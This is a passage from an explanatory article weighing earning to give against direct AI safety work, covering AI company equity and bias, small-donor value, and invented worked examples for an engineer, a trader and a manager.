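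Both sides accept that the risk is serious but disagree about what the companies would do if worried employees left. OpenAI's history offers some evidence. In November 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024, several senior members of a safety team resigned after the team reportedly did not receive computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

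These cases suggest that staff have power when enough of them act together, but a company can carry on without a few safety researchers. Bengio's advice is therefore most convincing for capabilities engineers, whose departure slows development even if the company ignores their reasons. A safety researcher who leaves should have somewhere better to go, as Benton did. The researcher in the example adds $400,000 a year through safety work, so moving to a job where they add only $100,000 would do more harm than good unless their influence or the harm they avoid made up the difference.

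### Do shares bias people's judgement?

An employee who owns shares gains if the company grows, which gives them a motive to believe that its growth is safe. The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, thinks utilitarians are especially at risk of this bias, because they can often convince themselves that a self-serving act is for the general good. Karnofsky has argued for safety measures that don't slow companies down, and Transformer reported that critics see this as an example of such reasoning.

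One reply is that people who have pledged to donate their shares gain less personally. But at the offer price, each Anthropic founder who gives away $16 billion would still have about $4 billion. If the share price rises by 10 per cent, that founder gets $400 million richer and has another $1.6 billion to donate. A sincere altruist may care more about the $1.6 billion. The pledge weakens the selfish reason to want the company to grow but adds a charitable one, and either could bias a person's view of the risks.

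Attachment to the work can bias researchers, as money can. Bengio wrote that he had played down the dangers for years because he needed to believe he could keep doing the work he loved. Researchers who give away all their company shares can still have this bias.

The evidence on how shares affect employees' decisions is mostly anecdotal. Coxon left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once they owned their shares. That fits the idea that people stay until they receive their shares ("golden handcuffs"), but people may also need several years to lose faith in an employer.

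Hubinger's statement shows that a senior employee can publicly give a frightening estimate of the risk. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, said Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before there was money in language models. It's harder to tell whether owning shares affects what people do about a risk they openly admit.

There is firmer evidence that shares can keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressured departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their equity. Staff who signed were also barred from revealing that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped after a public outcry.

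Comparing employees' views with outsiders' wouldn't settle the question, because people who think a company is making AI safer are more likely to join it. It would be better to ask the same people for their estimates before they receive shares and again several years later, though they would also have learned more about AI by then.

Some people think safety staff should refuse shares. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith's post about his move, one reader thought refusing mattered most for people whose independence might become important later. Another replied that keeping shares could make a warning more credible, because the speaker would be going against their own financial interest. But this reader thought that mattered little when speaking to people outside the company, where it was better to have no visible conflict.

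The safety researcher in the example could refuse shares and still do most of the same good, because donations make up only $60,000 of their $520,000 total. The engineer would do much less good without shares if most of the $500,000 comes from them, because the job does almost no good apart from the donation.

### Can a newcomer expect the same fortune?

Early Anthropic employees became rich enough to be major donors, but few people expected this. Even in July 2021, several months after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, most of the money Todd counted came from Facebook and FTX fortunes. Stock mentions an early employee who was asked in his interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and who said yes but resigned before receiving any equity.

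Looking only at Anthropic leaves out the startups that failed, such as FTX. A new employee's shares also start at a much higher price than the early staff's did. Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion at the closing price on 4 December, so it would have to reach about $12 trillion for those shares to rise tenfold. New staff can still donate a lot, since AI companies pay some safety researchers millions of dollars a year. But if the shares did rise tenfold, the founders and early employees would also have far more to give, so each dollar a new employee donated to AI safety would probably do less good.

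## Who should still earn to give to reduce AI risk?

Few people will join an AI company early enough to make a fortune, so most people who earn to give will donate from a professional salary. 80,000 Hours doesn't think this is typically the best way to do good, but wants many people to consider it. On its current page about the subject, 80,000 Hours recommends it mainly to people who:

- could donate a lot and don't know of a better option
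- really want a particular job that pays well
- are already doing well in a lucrative career and don't want to leave it
- can't find direct work that suits them

80,000 Hours also suggests earning to give to people who are very unsure which problem matters most, because donors can change causes more easily than workers can. Its advice still describes Sam Bankman-Fried as charged with fraud, although a jury convicted him in 2023, so 80,000 Hours probably wrote most of it before AI company staff looked likely to become major donors.

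The table compares the page with the main exceptions that the charity or Todd named in earlier years.

| Reason to earn to give | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 | Current page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional earning power | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| No direct job that suits the person | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal constraints or preferences | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Already succeeding at it | Yes | – | Consider switching | Yes |
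| Very unsure which cause to support | Yes | – | – | Yes |

The 2018 article was about hiring, so that column is nearly empty. The advice to people already earning to give changed most, and the charity now accepts that they may want to stay.

80,000 Hours no longer mentions MacAskill's target of 15 per cent or his suggestion that traders wait a year or two before leaving.

The reasons for earning to give that have lasted mostly concern the person rather than how much money the field has. One reply in an early EA Forum thread, *What do you think of "How Important is Marginal Earning to Give?"?*, ranked the considerations similarly, with personal fit first and whether a cause was shorter of money or people fourth.

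Todd's newest advice also depends on career stage. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, a podcast from May 2026, he described three scenarios, ranging from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) by 2029 to a decades-long plateau. Todd doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline, because a senior official has far more influence today than a new graduate. By that reasoning, the graduate loses less by spending a few years earning and learning.

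### Should it be the default?

The blogger Celeste thinks earning to give should be close to the default for anyone who isn't a genius or a saint. Her main argument is that people produce more when they specialise in what they are best at, so someone good at a lucrative job should do it and pay others to do good.

She also pointed out that donations can rise much faster than pay. A London technology worker who takes home €55,000 and spends €45,000 can give €10,000. If their take-home pay rose to €100,000 and their spending stayed the same, they could give €55,000, which is more than five times as much on less than twice the pay.

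But Celeste made a partial exception for AI safety in a footnote, because she thought it needed very good people and that money couldn't simply meet that need. Her argument therefore applies better to malaria or animal welfare than to AI risk.

Lydia Nottingham replied that even Celeste's typical technology worker should hesitate to earn to give. People at AI companies would soon have billions to give away, perhaps more than anyone knew how to spend. A few donors earn far more than the rest, so Nottingham thought people should earn to give only if they were aiming to make very large donations. AI would also probably replace the worker within about two to six years, after they had donated less than $100,000 to $300,000 in total.

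Nottingham suggested they spend those years building management ability, good judgement and deep knowledge of AI systems. They could also do important research in an ordinary academic post, or start an organisation with money from outside the movement.

In the comments, Celeste found the point about Anthropic's billions convincing and liked the idea of using ordinary jobs this way. She wasn't convinced that AI would transform the economy so soon, and noted that the worker could donate to AI safety.

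Automation is a weaker argument against earning to give than it looks. If AI can replace a good programmer within six years, it can probably replace many junior safety researchers at around that time too. The choice should therefore depend on how much good the person could do in each job before then. Someone with a research offer can start now, but someone who needs four more years of training might do more good by donating in the meantime.

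The argument about very large earners doesn't show that small donations are worthless. An engineer has to compare donating $40,000 with their other options, not with Moskovitz's fortune. The large donations expected from AI company staff are a better reason to hesitate, at least for donors who would support the same projects.

Readers of Celeste's blog, ceselder, raised practical objections. A software developer at Giving What We Can was confident that better developers hadn't applied for the job, and that their extra donations didn't make up for their not applying. Another reader had left a quantitative trading firm after discovering white-collar crime, and warned that such a workplace gradually changes what seems normal.

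### What can smaller donors add?

In *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (2021), Todd argued that a small donation can do about as much good per dollar as a large one. Even if the donation only replaces money from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker can spend that money on another project.

Todd thought smaller donors could sometimes do better than this by making the small grants that foundations miss. They may also know a promising person whom no foundation has met, and can help that person through graduate school or a change of career.

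Speed can matter as well. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving recalled funding two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought a slower decision would probably have lost them. A donor who already knew and trusted such people could decide within days to promise them a few months' pay.

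Abraham Rowe's *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (2023) shows how little money a new project may need. Rowe was running an animal welfare group from an apartment and spending perhaps $300 a month of his own money on it when someone donated about $500. The group could then buy supplies or hire a contractor. It later became part of Wild Animal Initiative.

Rowe also wanted charities to have more donors who give $1,000 to $25,000 a year. He compared a charity that gets $850,000 of its $1 million budget from one funder with another that gets $10,000 from each of 100 people. If every donor has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the first charity has a 10 per cent chance of losing most of its budget. The second charity's chance of losing even a fifth of its budget is well under 1 per cent, provided its donors decide independently.

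Rowe imagined 5,000 more people each giving $20,000 a year, or $100 million a year. That is about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Raising this much would be hard, since only about 310 people in the 2024 EA Survey said they were earning to give, and most people who earn to give donate far less than $20,000 a year.

#### The case against small donations

A project may still need money because other funders had good reasons to turn it down. Todd warned that large grantmakers had already rejected many organisations that say they have a funding gap, and 80,000 Hours calls this a real problem even for professionals. A donor who has only an evening for research may not find out why other funders declined.

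Choosing where to give also takes time. Todd suggested that people giving $100,000 to $2 million a year specialise in one area and spend one or two days a month on research. If this research makes their donations 10 per cent more effective, it's worth an extra $100,000 a year in donations for someone who gives $1 million, but only $4,000 for someone who gives $40,000. A long-time donor said in an EA Forum *AMA* ("ask me anything") that giving independently would probably have done more good than giving through funds, but would have taken more time and energy than they wanted to spend.

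A smaller donor can let a fund decide where to give the money, but then adds little independent judgement. Another option is a donor lottery, in which someone who puts $40,000 into a $400,000 pool has a 10 per cent chance of deciding where all of it goes. Only the winner needs to do the research.

In *Debate*, a commenter called Caleb doubted that more people should earn to give. Nearly every funder Caleb had spoken to thought there were too few very exciting projects. Caleb also said that many people in direct work wouldn't earn much more elsewhere, and that they hear about good giving opportunities through their jobs.

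These objections imply that direct work is more valuable than small donations for people who can do both well, but they don't give someone without a suitable job offer a reason not to donate. *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* (2022) similarly argued that growth in funding had made some careers more valuable than earning to give, but had not made donations pointless.

### What is it like after ten years?

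Alex, a quantitative trader in London, says he and his wife donated about £1.5 million in a decade, or 46 per cent of their gross income. They spent around £550,000, saved the same amount and paid £700,000 in tax. Their income put them in the top 1 per cent of British households, but they spent roughly as much as a household at the 90th percentile.

Alex's experience counts against David Brooks's prediction that a donor in finance would lose interest in giving. Alex agreed with Brooks that people become more like those around them, but he chose to spend time with other effective altruists as well as with traders. By about 2021, however, many effective altruists treated earning to give as strange, and he had to keep some distance from the movement to stay motivated.

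He also likes trading. He doubts that even a fifth of people who earn to give would rather do something else, and thinks those who would should probably stop. Serious burnout in 2018 greatly reduced his later income and donations, so his first advice to young effective altruists would be to avoid it.

In *AMA*, a December 2024 question-and-answer session, Alex said his best donations were probably to 80,000 Hours in 2014 and to a group that later helped found new charities in 2015. Each was more than 15 per cent of the recipient's budget. These examples support Rowe's case for funding small organisations early. But about half of Alex's money went to global poverty and most of the rest to building the movement, so his experience provides little evidence about how to find good AI safety projects.

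Alex would encourage the typical person who answers the EA Survey to try earning to give, or another job outside the EA movement, early in their career. He guessed that only about 35 per cent of the students and young professionals at the movement's main conferences should do this, because organisers choose attendees partly for their ability to do direct work. This is only one donor's opinion.

### What should an applicant ask an employer?

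In *Earn To Give $1M/year or Work Directly?* (2022), Yonatan Cale proposed that applicants ask whether the organisation would rather hire them, or hire its next-best candidate and receive their donation. Raising the donation until the answer changes gives the amount at which the organisation would value both options equally.

Three organisations gave Cale very different answers:

- **Centre for Effective Altruism:** Ben West had averaged about $2 million a year from earning to give, but thought his work there was worth more. He could think of only two applicants who perhaps should have kept earning, and each made about $10 million a year.
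- **Effective Institutions Project:** Its figure was $150,000 to $200,000 a year, because it expected to fill jobs easily once it had the money.
- **One for the World:** Jack Lewars would usually take $1 million over his first choice. He could add $100,000 to the advertised salary, look again and keep the rest.

After FTX collapsed, West guessed that the amount he would pay for a year of someone's work had fallen by a factor of two or three. An old estimate, or one from a different organisation, is therefore a poor guide to what a particular organisation would pay now.

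Employers may also exaggerate how much a worker is worth. A commenter in *Debate* preferred to assume that workers are worth only what they're paid, since a manager loses out if the applicant donates to somebody else. That goes too far if money can't quickly buy a replacement, but Alex made a good related point. Clean water is worth thousands of dollars a year to him, but he wouldn't pay $1,000 for a year's supply because he can get it for much less. Applicants should therefore also ask how much it would cost to find someone equally good.

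### Three people, three answers

The figures below are invented, except where the text says otherwise.

| | Software engineer | Trader | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly donation | $40,000 | $1 million | $70,000 |
| Indifference amount | $100,000 | $350,000 | $360,000 |
| Chance of an offer | 10% | Has an offer | Has an offer |
| Better choice | Keep earning while applying | Donate | Take the job |

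#### The software engineer

If the engineer gets a safety job, the field gains the equivalent of $60,000 a year, even after losing the donation. Over three years that is $180,000, so a 10 per cent chance of getting the job is worth $18,000. If the applications take 150 hours of evenings and weekends, each hour is worth $120 to the field, so the engineer should apply.

Leaving work to apply full-time is a much worse bet. A year without pay means AI safety loses the $40,000 donation, so quitting makes sense only if it raises the chance of getting the job from 10 per cent to more than 32 per cent. 80,000 Hours gave similar advice in 2018 to people trying for competitive roles: "probably don't quit your job or bet the farm".

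The engineer should first check whether the 10 per cent is realistic. Ten applications with a 1 per cent chance each give a combined chance of almost 10 per cent, but only if employers judge independently. Someone who lacks a skill they all want could fail every time. guneyulasturker (2025) points out in *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* that even very capable people face repeated rejection. The engineer would probably learn more from a few applications with work tests, and from feedback where employers will give it, than from another month of reading career advice.

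Even with an offer, the engineer may do more good by donating, because they may be only slightly better than the runner-up. If the employer would be just as happy with the runner-up and a $30,000 donation, the engineer should keep donating. They could give through a fund such as the Long-Term Future Fund rather than assess projects alone.

#### The trader

This trader donates $1 million, far more than the trader in the earlier examples. Even if nobody else could do the research job, the nonprofit would value the trader's work at only $350,000 a year more than the salary. The donation is nearly three times that, and almost a quarter of what the Long-Term Future Fund spent on AI safety in 2023.

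New money could change this. In the middle case for AI company donations, the indifference amount for an irreplaceable researcher would rise to about $1.03 million, roughly equal to the donation. The trader might also suit a leading role, which Todd valued in 2021 at more than $3 million a year. West advised people who earn $750,000 or more to talk to employers before deciding that direct work couldn't compete.

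Some donors can offer expertise as well as money. One commenter on Cale's post calculated that $1 million a year could pay about nine independent AI safety researchers. West replied that if the donor were a senior machine learning engineer, those researchers might prefer the donor's mentorship to the money. The trader should ask a few researchers which they would prefer, and find out whether there are enough good projects to fund. If the trader has neither a good fund to give to nor time to research projects, much of the advantage of donating could disappear.

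#### The manager

The manager runs an engineering team at a technology company and has an offer of $180,000 a year from a safety nonprofit. Their own work there would be worth $300,000 a year. They could also supervise four junior researchers whom the nonprofit would otherwise have to reject, each of whom would add $60,000 a year beyond their pay. Together that is worth $540,000 a year, or $360,000 after the manager's salary.

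The manager should take the job, because the donation is only $70,000. If the nonprofit could hire someone 80 per cent as good for the same salary, the indifference amount would fall to $108,000, which is still more than the donation. The manager should check that the juniors are waiting for a supervisor and that the nonprofit can pay everyone for at least two years.

The manager could also try grantmaking, because 80,000 Hours regards a record of hiring people who then did well as a good sign of fit for it. But these jobs are hard to get without already understanding AI safety, so they may need to learn about the field first.

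The manager's household also has to be able to afford the move to direct work. When someone asked Alex the lowest salary he would accept for direct work, he said about £45,000 in ideal conditions, but he expected to need 125 to 250 per cent of that in practice, or roughly £56,000 to £112,000. He stressed that the figure depended on his own savings and plans. Applicants should work out their own minimum before an interview and tell the employer if the salary is too low.

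### Doing both, and changing back

Direct workers can still donate. If the manager gives a tenth of the new salary, the field loses $52,000 in donations instead of $70,000.

Some staff ask for a lower salary, which amounts to donating to their employer. That is reasonable only if they think no other group would use the money better. It can also use up savings they may need later.

A contributor to *Debate* suggested working three days a week for pay and volunteering for two. An engineer earning $200,000 would give up $80,000 before tax, twice the donation in the example. The arrangement makes most sense temporarily, to test the engineer's ability or build a record that could lead to a job.

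Savings make it easier to change direction. *Earning to Save* recommends that newcomers to effective altruism give about 1 per cent of their disposable income and save at least 10 per cent of their net income until they are financially secure. Someone who gives away half of a high salary from the start may be unable to accept a lower one later. Alex saved more after his burnout partly for this reason.

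Returning to a high-paying career gets harder with time. After leaving Google, Kaufman earned about a third of his old pay but thought he could still earn that much again. He noted in the comments on Rowe's post that people who stay in the movement for many years build skills and contacts that other employers value less.

The manager can estimate how much this risk matters. Suppose the manager achieves nothing in a year at the new job and then takes six months to find another well-paid post. The nonprofit has wasted $180,000 in salary, and AI safety has lost $105,000 in donations. If the job goes well and lasts three years, the field gains $870,000. The move is worth trying if the chance of success is above about 25 per cent, or about 50 per cent if success would last only one year.
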